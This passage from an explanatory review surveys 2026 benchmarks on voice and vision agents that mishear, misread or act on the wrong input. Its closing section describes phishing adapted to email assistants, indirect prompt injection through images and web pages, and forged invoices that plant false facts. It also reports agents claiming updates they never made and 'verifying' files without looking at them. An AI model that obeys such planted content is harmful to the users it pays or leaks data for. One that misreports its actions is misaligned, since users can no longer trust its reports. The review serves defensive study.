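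*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) later tested newer models with the same five voices and also found uneven results. The gap in success rate between each agent's best and worst voices was 27 points for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, 28 for Gemini and 15 for Grok. Across the agents, success rates were higher with an elderly woman's voice with no foreign accent in its description than with the Bengali, French and Marathi accents, but not reliably higher than with the Sichuan one. Gemini did best with the Sichuan voice. When Ray and Barres tested each agent separately and corrected for the number of comparisons, only Gemini's results differed reliably between voices.

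None of the agents asked for spellings or read values back more often with the voice it handled worst. If this also holds for real accents, agents do no extra checks for the callers they mishear most often.

### A misheard name

The retail agent must first find the caller's account, by email address or by name and ZIP code. In one failure that Ray and colleagues describe, noise and an unfamiliar accent lead the agent to mishear the name, so the lookup finds nobody. The agent then has to ask for a spelling, hear the letters correctly and combine them with what it already has. Finding the account was the main bottleneck in the failed calls that Ray and colleagues reviewed. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter.

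In one of the tasks, a caller named Mei Patel has forgotten her email address. She wants an easier jigsaw puzzle, and she wants her address corrected on her account and two orders. These requests take four changes to the database. Suppose the agent hears the "t" in her surname as a "d" and looks up "Padel" with the right ZIP code. It finds no such customer, so it can't open her account or list her orders. Its instructions forbid any change until it has identified her, so all four changes fail, even if it understood everything else.

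In the call that Ray and colleagues published, Google's agent found the caller's account, but only after it tried an email address she had never given and interrupted her as she spelled her surname. It received "P" in one turn and "A, T, E, L" in another, and combined them correctly. But it made only one of the four changes. It corrected the address on her account, told her it had also updated an order when it had not called the tool to do so, and never exchanged the puzzle.

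### Errors that better hearing would not fix

To find out how often calls fail for reasons like these, two people independently reviewed 91 failed calls and labelled the first critical error in each. Of these, 43 were clean calls from tasks that two text models had solved but most of the voice agents had not. The other 48 were realistic calls from tasks that most of the voice agents had solved on clean audio.

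| First critical error | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made a logical error | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent missed speech or went silent | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made the error | 9 | 5 |

Mishearing was the first error in 26 of the agents' 77 failed calls, about a third. This supports the view that better hearing alone wouldn't close the gap. Even if the agents had heard correctly, some of those 26 calls might have failed later, as the Patel call did after the agent had found the account.

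However, hearing and logic errors can't be fully separated. The "logical" category includes failures to ask for a spelling or confirm a value, which matter less when the agent hears well. Ray and colleagues also selected the tasks for the review, so the proportions may not hold for all failed calls.

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence and uses no audio. It tests the language model inside a cascade by sending it the caller's words as text. The benchmark has 490 simulated calls in seven languages, with mock tools that return an error when an argument is wrong. Only 53 of the calls garble or split the caller's words, so the model usually receives them intact.

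Six of the seven models earned between 82.3% and 88.7% of the available points for choosing the right tool, but only 64.9% to 78.1% for correct argument values and 42.4% to 73.3% for reaching the result the caller wanted. Since most of the calls had intact text, mishearing can't explain most of these losses. Mishra and colleagues also used language models to judge whether agents had obtained consent and whether their claims matched the tool results, but they haven't yet checked those scores against blinded human ratings.

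### Names, emails and codes

Hearing matters more when the agent has little else to do. In Ray and Barres's test, the agent calls someone to ask for a value missing from a record, then saves it. Most tasks involve one value. The simulated person who answers spells accurately on request and corrects any wrong read-back. A text agent completed all 200 tasks.

Each voice agent attempted every task in a regular call, a noisy call, and a call with interruptions and restarts. Four set-ups of the OpenAI, Google and xAI agents saved the exact value in all three calls for 14% to 41% of the tasks. The combined success rate was 60% for dates, 47% for phone numbers, 30% for people's names, 8% for email addresses and 2% for medications. Dates and phone numbers have narrow formats that rule out many mishearings. Medications also come from a fixed list, but the agents didn't have it. A pharmacy could give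 its agent that list, so a real service may do better than 2%.

The first value the agent recorded was wrong in 69% of cases for GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting, 65% for Gemini and 42% for Grok. Grok checked nearly every value. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini checked about two-thirds of their wrong values and half of their right ones, so whether they checked a value was only loosely related to whether it was wrong.

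Checking often failed to fix the error. Of the wrong values that the agents checked, 27% ended up right for GPT-Realtime-2, 37% for Gemini and 24% for Grok. The agents often repeated the mistake or made up a new value. Among the 347 values that were wrong at first, the share that ended up right was 10% with no spelling or read-back, 26% with only a read-back, 24% with only spelling and 35% with both. The agents chose when to check, so these differences don't show exactly how much each step helped.

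Agents did better when a stricter prompt required them to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct any error, get confirmation and only then save it. This raised the share of tasks that an agent got right in all three calls to between 37% and 54%, and made each call 21 to 28 seconds longer. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the action, as a later section explains.

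As in VoiceCodeBench, a call is less likely to be fully correct when the task needs several values. When the agent had to collect three values, it got each one right about 75% of the time but all three right in only 53% of calls. In tasks with two or three values, checking each value against the record before moving on and allowing another attempt raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. A shop's agent could do something similar by looking up an order number while the caller is still on the line.

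Reviewers attributed 81 of 90 failed calls in this test to the agent. They labelled 42 of those as mishearing and 16 as logical errors, whereas the two were about equally common in τ-Voice. Better speech recognition would therefore help most with exact values and less with long tasks. But a long call usually starts with an exact value, such as the caller's name, so it needs both accurate recognition and sound reasoning.

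### Corrections after a tool call

People also change what they are asking for while they speak. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 recordings of real speech from 12 people, including Korean and Russian speakers of English. The recordings contain pauses, false starts and corrections. To pass, an agent has to call exactly the right tools with the right arguments.

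| System | Passed, all recordings | Passed, self-corrections | Tool call before the speaker had finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60.0% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49.0% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Cascade (Whisper and GPT-4o) | 45.0% | 17.6% | not reported |
| Grok | 43.0% | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| Ultravox | 41.0% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

In one recording, the speaker asks for flights to Rome on 1 June, then changes the request to Milan on 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 sent its first tool call, with Rome as the destination, 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. The cascade also used Rome. Lin, Chen and colleagues explain that Whisper finalised the transcript before the correction arrived, so the language model never received the word "Milan". Of the six systems, only GPT-Realtime got a perfect score on this recording, with a search for flights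 to Milan on 3 June.

A flight search for the wrong city does no harm because the agent can search again. But a booking sent at the same moment would charge the customer for a flight to Rome, so the agent should hold it, like the plumber's payment, until the caller has clearly finished speaking.

Mid-sentence pauses, like the one after "Pay this", also cause failures. On recordings with such pauses, pass rates ranged from 33.3% for Grok and Ultravox to 55.6% for GPT-Realtime. Ultravox started talking before the speaker had finished in 47.9% of its turns.

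Interrupting an agent may not stop what it is doing. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out in their survey of how researchers test voice agents, *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, that an agent can stop speaking while an action is still in progress. A caller who says "No, wait" and hears silence may wrongly assume that a payment has stopped.

The opposite problem is an agent that acts without telling the caller. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken response to 22 of the 100 recordings but still made tool calls in 86% of those cases. A caller who hears nothing will probably repeat the request, and a payment could go out twice unless the application blocks duplicates.

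These recordings are more realistic than synthetic speech, but there are few of them. The self-correction scores match fractions of 17, such as 10 out of 17 for GPT-Realtime, so one recording changes a score by about 6 points. The language model that graded the arguments also had instructions to accept numbers within 5% of the right value, so it could have accepted 1,530 pounds for the plumber's invoice of 1,580.

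### Speech meant for someone else

In τ-Voice's realistic calls, callers sometimes say "hold on" or "give me a moment" to another person. Google's agent ignored 45% of these remarks, xAI's 21% and OpenAI's 10%. OpenAI's agent responded to every turn that needed a response, while Google's missed about a fifth of them. Making an agent more responsive may therefore make it react to more speech that isn't meant for it.

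These figures only show whether the agent spoke or stopped speaking. VG-Bench, which Negi and colleagues discuss in their survey, tests whether an agent calls a tool when it should stay silent. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) introduced the benchmark, which has 1,018 items. In 395 recordings, one person speaks both to the assistant and to someone nearby. In another 223, a person thinks aloud in words that sound like a command. The other 400 items compare the same command from the user and from a bystander, who has a different synthetic voice, sounds further away and speaks after a 0.6-second gap.

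The six models almost always obeyed the bystander. Kimi-Audio did best, but it stayed silent for only 14% of the bystander's commands and picked the right tool for only 53% of the user's. Step-Audio-R1.1 picked the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but stayed silent for just 1% of the bystander's. When people were thinking aloud, Gemini-3.8-flash did best, staying silent 68.6% of the time. When one person spoke to both the assistant and someone else, no model responded correctly in more than 41% of cases.

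Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on part of the data and tested it on the rest. After training, it ignored 91.3% of the bystander's commands, up from none, and still chose the right tool for every command from the nearby user. But it stayed silent for only 52% of the recordings of people thinking aloud, up from 50%, and a further round of training raised this to 60%. A change of voice or distance gives the model an audible cue, but someone thinking aloud may say the same words in the same voice as someone giving a command.

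Distance alone also affected the trained model, which ignored 60% of the user's own commands when they sounded far away. This follows the benchmark's rule, which allows only commands from close to the microphone, but it would annoy someone calling to a kitchen speaker from the next room.

Negi and colleagues stress that recognising a person's voice doesn't establish whether that person can authorise an action. A child may regularly use the family's smart speaker without being allowed to order from it, and a cloned voice could pass as a parent's.

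### Voice agents in autumn 2026

Newer agents still fail more often than they succeed on demanding calls. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial agents in 3,825 simulated conversations covering banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and giving directions to a pedestrian.

| Voice agent | Tasks completed | Word error rate on spoken credentials |
|---|---|---|
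| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 49.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 39.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 18.8% | 20.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | 1.1% | 33.3% |

The tasks differ from τ-Voice's, so the higher top score doesn't show how much the agents have improved. Subject matter makes a large difference. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 20.0% of the banking tasks and 67.4% of the travel tasks. It made the fewest errors on credentials, the details callers give to prove who they are, yet Grok completed more tasks overall, which is another sign that accurate hearing isn't enough to complete a task.

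Nova 2 Sonic ignored at least 96% of distractions in every setting, but it completed almost no tasks. An agent that does very little will rarely react to the wrong person, so a score for ignoring distractions is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

One successful call doesn't show that an agent is reliable. For Grok and GPT-Realtime-2.1, Bhosale and colleagues found that the chance of completing a task three times in a row was roughly half the chance of completing it once. Ray and Barres also ran their 200 tasks three times under regular conditions, using GPT-Realtime-2 and the stricter prompt. The agent's scores were similar across the runs, at 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0%, but only 103 of the tasks succeeded every time. A company that tests each task once could easily miss this inconsistency.

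There is also little evidence from real calls. Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluations checked either the tools' actions or the resulting state of an outside system. Of the 21 that tested whether an agent completed a task, only 5 used real human speech. The simulated callers in τ-Voice and DuplexWorld are more patient than real people, so real calls may go worse. But a company can give its agent information that many of these tests leave out, such as a customer list that would let it match "Padel" to Patel and ask the caller which is right.

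## Misread photos, documents and screens

A customer sends a hotel's assistant a rough floor plan for a wedding and asks for a budget. Someone has pencilled "CANCELED" beside one small table, so the budget must leave out that table and its chairs. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave this task to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model opened the drawing, used the right prices and built a spreadsheet with working formulas, but it entered 28 chairs instead of 27, which raised the total from 215 dollars to 220.

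The wrong value was a valid entry, like the thermostat setting of 32, so the spreadsheet showed no warning. The error is also harder to trace than a misheard word in a transcript.

### From the picture to the argument

Detail first disappears when software shrinks the picture. On the plumber's invoice, shrinking leaves a digit 11 pixels tall and reduces a decimal point from 4 pixels across to less than 2. If the point fades into the paper, the assistant may read "1,580.00" as "158000". An application can avoid much of this loss by sending only the quarter of the photograph that contains the total, which leaves the same digit 23 pixels tall.

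The model then divides the picture into patches. If each patch is 28 by 28 pixels, the shrunken invoice has about 1,500 of them. A digit 11 pixels tall is perhaps 6 or 7 pixels wide, so "1,580" is about as wide as one patch, and the edge of a patch can cut through the number.

An image encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and mixes in information from the other patches. This mixing can connect the amount with the word "Total" beside it. But a vector doesn't contain characters, so ordinary software can't check whether the 8 was preserved.

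The language model now writes out what the picture shows, one piece of text at a time. It draws on the image vectors and on everything else in the conversation. A simple formula shows how the two combine:

*p*(value | image, context) ∝ *p*(image | value) × *p*(value | context)

The first factor on the right is how well a value fits the pixels. The second is how likely the value is given all the model's other information. Suppose the blurred digit fits an 8 and a 3 equally well, and an earlier quote from the plumber makes 1,530 nine times as likely as 1,580. Then 1,530 has a probability of 90%. Even if 1,580 fits the pixels four times as well, 1,530 is still more likely, with a probability of 9/13, or 69%. The formula explains why a misread amount usually looks reasonable, although models don't apply it explicitly and may weigh the two factors badly.

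Expectations often help, for example when the line items add up to 1,580. They do the most harm when a document differs from what everyone expected, such as when the price has gone up or the plumber has changed banks. That is also when the user most needs an accurate reading. Liu, Dong and colleagues have a category for the extreme form of this error, in which a model makes up an invoice amount from blurry evidence when it should have admitted uncertainty or tried another tool.

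A model can read every number in a table correctly and still choose the wrong one, because the amount may be dozens of image patches away from its column heading and row label. If the model slips by one row, it returns the price of a different part, and if it slips by one column, it returns the tax. It can easily lose the units in the same way, since a heading such as "in thousands of pounds" appears once at the top and applies to every figure below.

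Finally, the assistant has to enter the value in the tool call. A German invoice shows 1,580 as "1.580,00", and a careless conversion turns that into 1.58. The amount field also might not include a currency, so the payment tool would receive the same input for 1,580 euros and 1,580 pounds.

In a long task, the assistant may act on a picture many steps after looking at it, using only its own notes. *Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether relying on notes causes harm. It used 380 research tasks, each with a folder of 5 to 12 documents, pictures, recordings or videos. In one experiment, software removed each picture or recording from the conversation once the model had written down what mattered in it. For two Gemini models that also kept a checklist of the task, this cut the input by 42% and 53%, and their scores rose by less than one point. So notes can adequately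 replace the picture, at least when the model can reopen the file, as it could here. But a model has little reason to reopen a file when its notes look complete, even if they say "total 1,530" and one of those digits was blurred in the picture.

### Documents and receipts

TOBench, the source of the wedding budget, has 100 tasks. Of these, 67 come from customer service, including insurance, travel and online shopping, and the other 33 involve making things such as slides and advertisements. The assistants can use tools for jobs such as editing spreadsheets, processing PDFs and searching the web. A task counts as solved only if the result passes every one of its checks:

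*S* = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₘ

Each *e* is 1 if the assistant passes a check and 0 if it fails, so a single misread field can make the whole task fail. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best model, solved 41.0% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 32.0%, and people solved 94.0%.

These scores reflect planning, editing and, in some tasks, listening, as well as reading. Liu, Dong and colleagues sorted the failures by hand to find their causes. Tool errors were the most widespread. Models chose the wrong tool, left out a necessary step or supplied invalid arguments. When models chose the right kind of tool, more of their failures came from errors in perception and in combining information from different sources. Stronger models made fewer basic tool errors, so perception and combination errors made up a larger share of their failures.

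The perception errors include misread invoice fields, tables and screenshots, so such misreadings do happen in realistic office tasks. But this doesn't tell us how likely a model is to misread any one field on an invoice. That likelihood must depend heavily on the document, since a model that reads a printed PDF perfectly may fail on a crumpled restaurant receipt with similar fields.

Some errors look like misreadings but have other causes. A model can edit the wrong worksheet, or use a plain-text tool on a PDF and get nothing readable. A sharper scan wouldn't help with the PDF, because the model never sees the page. Liu, Dong and colleagues also found models that "verified" a finished document by checking that the file existed or had the right dimensions, without looking at the page.

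### Screens and positions

An assistant that operates a computer through screenshots often has to supply a position as well as a value. Its tool call might specify a click by its distance in pixels from the left and top of the screen. Shrinking the screenshot magnifies errors in that position. If the screen is 3,840 pixels wide and the model sees a version 1,456 pixels wide, every distance on the screen is 2.64 times as large as in the picture. A click that is 5 pixels off in the picture lands 13 pixels off on the screen, which may be enough to miss a small checkbox or hit the button next to it. The application also has to convert the position to the screen's full size. A button at (1,000, 600) in the small picture is at about (2,637, 1,582) on the real screen, so without the conversion the application will click in the wrong place.

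One TOBench task required this kind of precision on an image of a lease rather than a live screen. A rental agent asked for electronic signatures on the landlord's and tenant's lines. The assistant had to find both lines, scale the signatures to fit and place them without covering any text. Qwen 3.5 Plus adjusted the positions from its 5th turn to its 40th. In the final image, both signatures were too large, the landlord's overlapped the printed labels, and the tenant's was far from its line and covered part of the footer.

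The model could read the words "LANDLORD'S SIGNATURE" and still fail to place something above them. Reading a label and locating it precisely are separate abilities, so a good score in reading text doesn't guarantee accurate clicks. Even 35 turns of correction didn't fix the problem. Looking again only helps if the model can judge from the new picture how far off it is.

Desktop tests by Chiba and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the error rate for clicking, which one failed contract can't provide. Their Gemini agent failed 38.2% of OSWorld tasks even when it received the instructions in writing, but those failures include bad plans as well as misread screens and missed buttons.

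Developers can avoid some of these errors by having the model identify a button or field by name instead of by its position on the screen. Many web pages and programs can supply a list of these names, so the model can output "Confirm payment" and ordinary software can find the button. This doesn't work for a scanned contract or a remote desktop that only sends pictures. Names also can't distinguish between buttons that share one, which is common in lists where every row has its own "Delete".

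### Everyday scenes from a phone or smart glasses

Pictures of a shop shelf or a kitchen are less orderly than documents, and people tend to refer to things in them by pointing. In *EgoBench*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,590 tasks about 68 short videos filmed from the user's point of view. Some of the videos came from the researchers' own phones and smart glasses, and the others came from a public collection.

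In one task, a shopper is holding two bottles of wine. The assistant has to look up both prices, search for wines under 150 yuan from the same country as the bottle with the gold cap, and add the cheapest to the shopping cart. The country isn't visible in the video, so the assistant must first recognise the bottle and then find it in the shop's database. If it picks the other bottle, it may search French wines instead of Italian ones. The final tool call would still look correct, because it would add a real wine at a correct price.

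The simulated shopper never names a product, even if the assistant asks. This forces the assistant to use the video, but it also makes the test harder than real life, where most people could read out the label.

To succeed, the assistant had to make all the required tool calls and leave the database in the right state. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest average success rate, 34.95% across three styles of conversation. The rate was 36.21% in ordinary conversations, 27.03% with an impatient user who made irrelevant remarks, and 41.60% when the user gave all the instructions in one message.

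In the single-message version, Gemini left the database in the right state in 52.65% of the tasks, about 11 percentage points more than its full success rate. In those extra cases, it did so without making every required call. Skipping some calls may have been harmless, such as a tax calculation at the end. Others may have been lookups that the result depended on, in which case Gemini got the right result by guessing.

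| Setting | Videos | Tasks | Average success, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 18 | 270 | 22.86% |
| Shop | 10 | 454 | 21.38% |
| Kitchen | 4 | 175 | 16.66% |
| Warehouse | 25 | 375 | 13.31% |
| Restaurant | 11 | 316 | 9.05% |

Liu, Niu and colleagues attribute the higher scores in homes and shops partly to familiar objects and distinctive packaging. Warehouses are cluttered and full of unusual equipment. Restaurant tasks involve crowded menus and similar dishes, but they also require more filtering by price, allergens and nutrition, so misread images are not the only cause of the low score there. The small number of videos also makes the scores less reliable. All 175 kitchen tasks use the same four clips, so one badly filmed clip could noticeably lower the average.

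These assistants are also limited by what the camera captures. Video from smart glasses is often shaky, and the object that matters may be in view for only a moment. With a still photograph, the assistant has no other frame to check. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic don't receive the date stored in an image file, so an assistant asked about "the milk I photographed yesterday" has to get the photo's date from another source.

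### Sorting failures by their cause

Liu, Niu and colleagues used fixed rules to sort the failures in EgoBench, so no language model had to judge them. The rules run in a set order, and each failed task gets the first label that fits. The first rule catches tool calls in the wrong format. The second catches perception errors, which it defines through the names of the items that the assistant should have recognised:

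Perception error ⇔ for at least one expected name *v*, no lookup by the assistant matches *v*.

Later rules catch a wrong user ID, a missing tool call and an unwanted database change. Perception and logic errors were the two largest groups.

The definition is objective, but it also counts errors that aren't misreadings. An assistant that recognised the gold-capped bottle but forgot to look it up would count as misperceiving it. Because the perception rule comes before the logic rule, a task with both problems counts only as a perception error. The rule can also miss real misreadings. An assistant that can't tell which bottle the user means could look up every wine on the shelf, and one of those lookups would match. Gemini made many calls beyond the required ones, and only 8.4% of its calls matched the reference solutions, so a match doesn't prove it recognised the item at once.

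Errors in Omni-Workspace show a similar mixture. Eighteen models attempted its tasks, and the best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 65.93 out of 100. This is an average of partial scores, so it can't be compared with the share of solved tasks in the other benchmarks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that misperception and bad searches were the most common errors in single steps. They separately counted errors in which a model lost track of the task. The most common of these was forgetting a requirement, and others included losing or misusing evidence the model had already found. For example, a model might read a total correctly at step 4 but use a different figure at step 30.

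Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, studied assistants that examine files by writing and running their own programs. These assistants can read text and usually images, but they must first convert audio and video into transcripts and still frames. The researchers labelled 200 attempts by hand, covering 6,268 steps, then checked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against those labels and used it to label more.

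One analysis sorts the failures of four AI assistants on OmniGAIA, a benchmark of questions that combine pictures, sound or video with web research, into six categories by cause. Finding or using outside knowledge was the largest problem for Claude Sonnet (43% of failures), Kimi (40%) and MiniMax (35%). For GPT-5.4 at its low effort setting, it accounted for 27% of failures, faulty tools or software for 21%, and too little exploration of the files for 20%. Errors in perceiving video were prominent only for MiniMax, at 28%. These shares may depend partly on labels assigned by GPT-5.5. None of the categories is specifically for still images, so a misread sign in a photograph would have to be counted under another heading.

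One of their examples shows how an assistant can recognise what is in a video and still answer wrongly. The question includes a video of a surfing town in British Columbia and asks how far boats must stay from killer whales just offshore. GPT-5.4 correctly recognised the town as Tofino but answered 400 metres, based on a rule for a protected area of southern British Columbia. That area doesn't cover the waters off Tofino, where the required distance was 200 metres.

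### Replacing the model's perception

Labels depend on somebody's judgement about which error came first. A more direct method is to give the assistant perfect readings and see how many more tasks it completes. On the OmniSmartHome benchmark, this raised goal accuracy only from 47.1% to 51.1%, eliminating about one failure in thirteen. Misreadings may have occurred in more of the failed tasks, since a task with both a misreading and a bad plan still fails even with the correct reading. But the result is good evidence that better perception alone would achieve little on this benchmark.

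How much a perfect reading would help must vary with the task. If the assistant only has to copy an invoice total into a payment, a perfect reading would prevent nearly all errors. If it has to combine the reading with six lookups and a set of rules, it could still fail at many other steps.

Chen and colleagues ran the opposite test. They blocked GPT-5.4, at its high effort setting, from opening the images directly, but it could still use separate tools such as OCR.

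| Benchmark | Score with direct image reading | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGAIA (research questions) | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| SocialOmni, level 1 (people in videos) | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| SocialOmni, level 2 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| LVOmniBench (long videos) | 58.0 | 41.0 |
| VideoZeroBench (difficult video questions) | 27.2 | 19.0 |

On OmniGAIA, the model did slightly better without seeing the pictures, but the gap was only about eleven of 360 answers, so direct viewing made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that many such questions need only text or a shallow look at the image. On the two benchmarks that depend most on visual detail, scores dropped by 17 and 8.2 points when the model couldn't view the images directly. The model still had some access to the images in this test, because it could write programs to analyse them and, under the study's general rules, download other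 models to help.

OmniGAIA also shows that results depend heavily on how developers connect separate perception tools to a model. Chen and colleagues tested two ready-made systems that both used GPT-5.4 at high effort as their central model. OmniAgent scored 66.4 and Agent-Omni scored 41.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which processes images, sound and video directly, scored 66.1. A developer who replaces a model's own image reading with separate tools could therefore get about the same result or a much worse one.

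Changes unrelated to image quality also made a large difference. GPT-5.4's score on OmniGAIA rose from 55.0 at low effort to 75.0 at the highest setting. At high effort, adding written procedures that another assistant had distilled from records of earlier attempts raised the score from 61.4 to 76.7, eliminating about 40% of the failures. Better perception may still explain some of these gains, because an assistant that works harder or follows a good procedure may examine more frames or recheck a doubtful word.

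Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested how much it helps a model to be able to return to files. In one version of their benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash could open, crop, convert and reopen files as it worked. In the other, it received the full contents of every file at the start and could still search the web and do calculations, but it couldn't return to the files. It scored 55.62 in the first version and 33.43 in the second. The loss of media-processing tools explains part of the gap, which was largest on tasks that needed them. But the score also fell, from 60.87 to 40.98, on tasks that required only inspection, searching and reasoning, so receiving every file at the start didn't make up for being unable to reopen them. For the plumber's invoice, returning to the file could mean reopening the photograph just before the payment and enlarging the total.

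## Images and audio made to deceive

Noise and blur cause accidental errors, most of which benefit no one. If blur makes the assistant misread one digit of the plumber's account number, the bank may reject the payment. But a fraudster who edits the invoice replaces the whole number with their own.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate deception. Suppose an assistant handles 999 out of 1,000 ordinary invoices correctly. A fraudster who works out why it got the other one wrong can send only invoices like that one. The assistant might then fail on nearly all of the fraudster's invoices and still score 99.9% in its developer's tests.

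Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, found this pattern in email assistants. They first tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus on phishing emails (fraudulent messages that ask for things like passwords) from public collections. All six models caught every email. The researchers then used emails adapted to each assistant. Claude and Gemini still did fairly well, but the other four did much worse. Qwen and Kimi often did what the emails asked, while GPT and Grok missed many of the emails but complied less often. Of nine other assistants tested, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The assistants only chose actions and drafted replies, so no real passwords leaked.

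An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 39%.

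Real attempts aren't independent, and the participants could see the conversation and the exact tool call they had to trigger, which a real attacker couldn't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But attackers can practise on one model and then attack another. The 44 attacks in the researchers' sample that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

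### Planted commands and false facts

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) distinguishes two ways deceptive content can lead to a harmful tool call. In the command route, the content includes an instruction and the assistant obeys it. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the instruction comes from an outside source, such as a web page or document. In the false-fact route, the content makes the assistant falsely believe that a precondition for the action is met.

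A forged invoice could mislead an assistant with either a command or a false fact. It could include an instruction to pay somebody else, or it could show a plumber's name above a fraudster's account number. In the second case, the only command is the user's own "Pay this", which the assistant follows faithfully.

A filter that looks for commands would pass the second invoice, because it contains a name, an account number and a total, just like a genuine one. A stricter filter wouldn't help, because only comparing the account number with the plumber's earlier bank details would show that it is wrong.

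Zhang, Zheng and Yang compared planted commands with false beliefs by replaying GPT-5.4's recorded plans for 4,805 unsafe tasks. About four-fifths of the tasks involved planted commands and the rest false beliefs. A defence that relied only on safety instructions in the prompt let through 51.0% of the command tasks and 85.7% of the false-belief tasks. Without a defence, every unsafe action in the replay would have run, so these figures measure how well the defence worked, not how often a live assistant would be deceived.

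Using another model as a judge didn't solve the problem. In a 500-task test, GPT-5.4 approved 99% of the unsafe actions. The best of four improved versions approved 79%, and with it only 71% of the harmless tasks succeeded. The researchers' solution, which a later section covers, requires evidence certificates from separate software.

Simple consistency checks can also fail to catch false information. One check compares the domain of an email's sender with the domain of its links. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) includes 73 phishing emails that pass this check because the fraudster uses a single domain they control for both. The check raised very few false alarms in the main test, but 98.4% of the honest emails there had matching domains. False alarms rose sharply on 100 honest emails that linked to other companies' services, such as shared documents and meeting tools.

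### Text planted in images and web pages

A web assistant passes the user's request and the page's contents to the same model, which has to distinguish the user's instructions from words that are merely part of the page. A filter that scans only the page's text will miss instructions planted in a picture.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email program. The user gives the assistant an ordinary task and leaves it unsupervised. The assistant then encounters on-screen instructions to do something harmful, such as deleting a file or sending out private data. The table shows how often five of the eight assistants completed the harmful task, as judged by a majority of three language models.

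| Assistant | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

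The browser assistants could also read the planted text in the page's code, so their results don't show how well text in a picture works on its own. The computer-use assistants worked from screenshots and had extra defences from Anthropic. The two groups also faced different sets of harmful tasks.

The user's own request strongly affected whether the assistant attempted the planted task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it in 96.7% of cases when asked to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when asked to summarise them. A planted request to send something fits in easily with writing replies. Warnings in the assistant's standing instructions had no consistent effect. An assistant that only summarises emails is probably safer without a tool for sending them.

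These models are now old, but in *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two newer commercial systems on planted commands and on deceptive page design, such as misleading pop-ups and preselected options. They counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the assistant could complete a harmless version of the same task.

| System | Planted commands | Deceptive design |
|---|---|---|
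| Claude Computer Use (Haiku 4.5) | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini Computer Use (3.7 Flash) | 14.3% | 25.5% |

Assistants sometimes took unsafe actions even when the page contained no attack text. For example, an assistant choosing a course might fill in an unrelated credit-card field because it looks like part of the form. On pages with deceptive design, the text version of Browser Use, an open-source assistant, took the unsafe action in 41.3% of cases without persuasive attack text and 36.3% with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that explicit attack text sometimes makes the model more cautious.

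The software around the model also affects how well an assistant resists attacks. Two assistants, Agent-E and Skyvern 2.0, both used GPT-4o, but Agent-E resisted 83.8% of the attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 42.9%. The attacks included harmful requests from users as well as deceptive pages.

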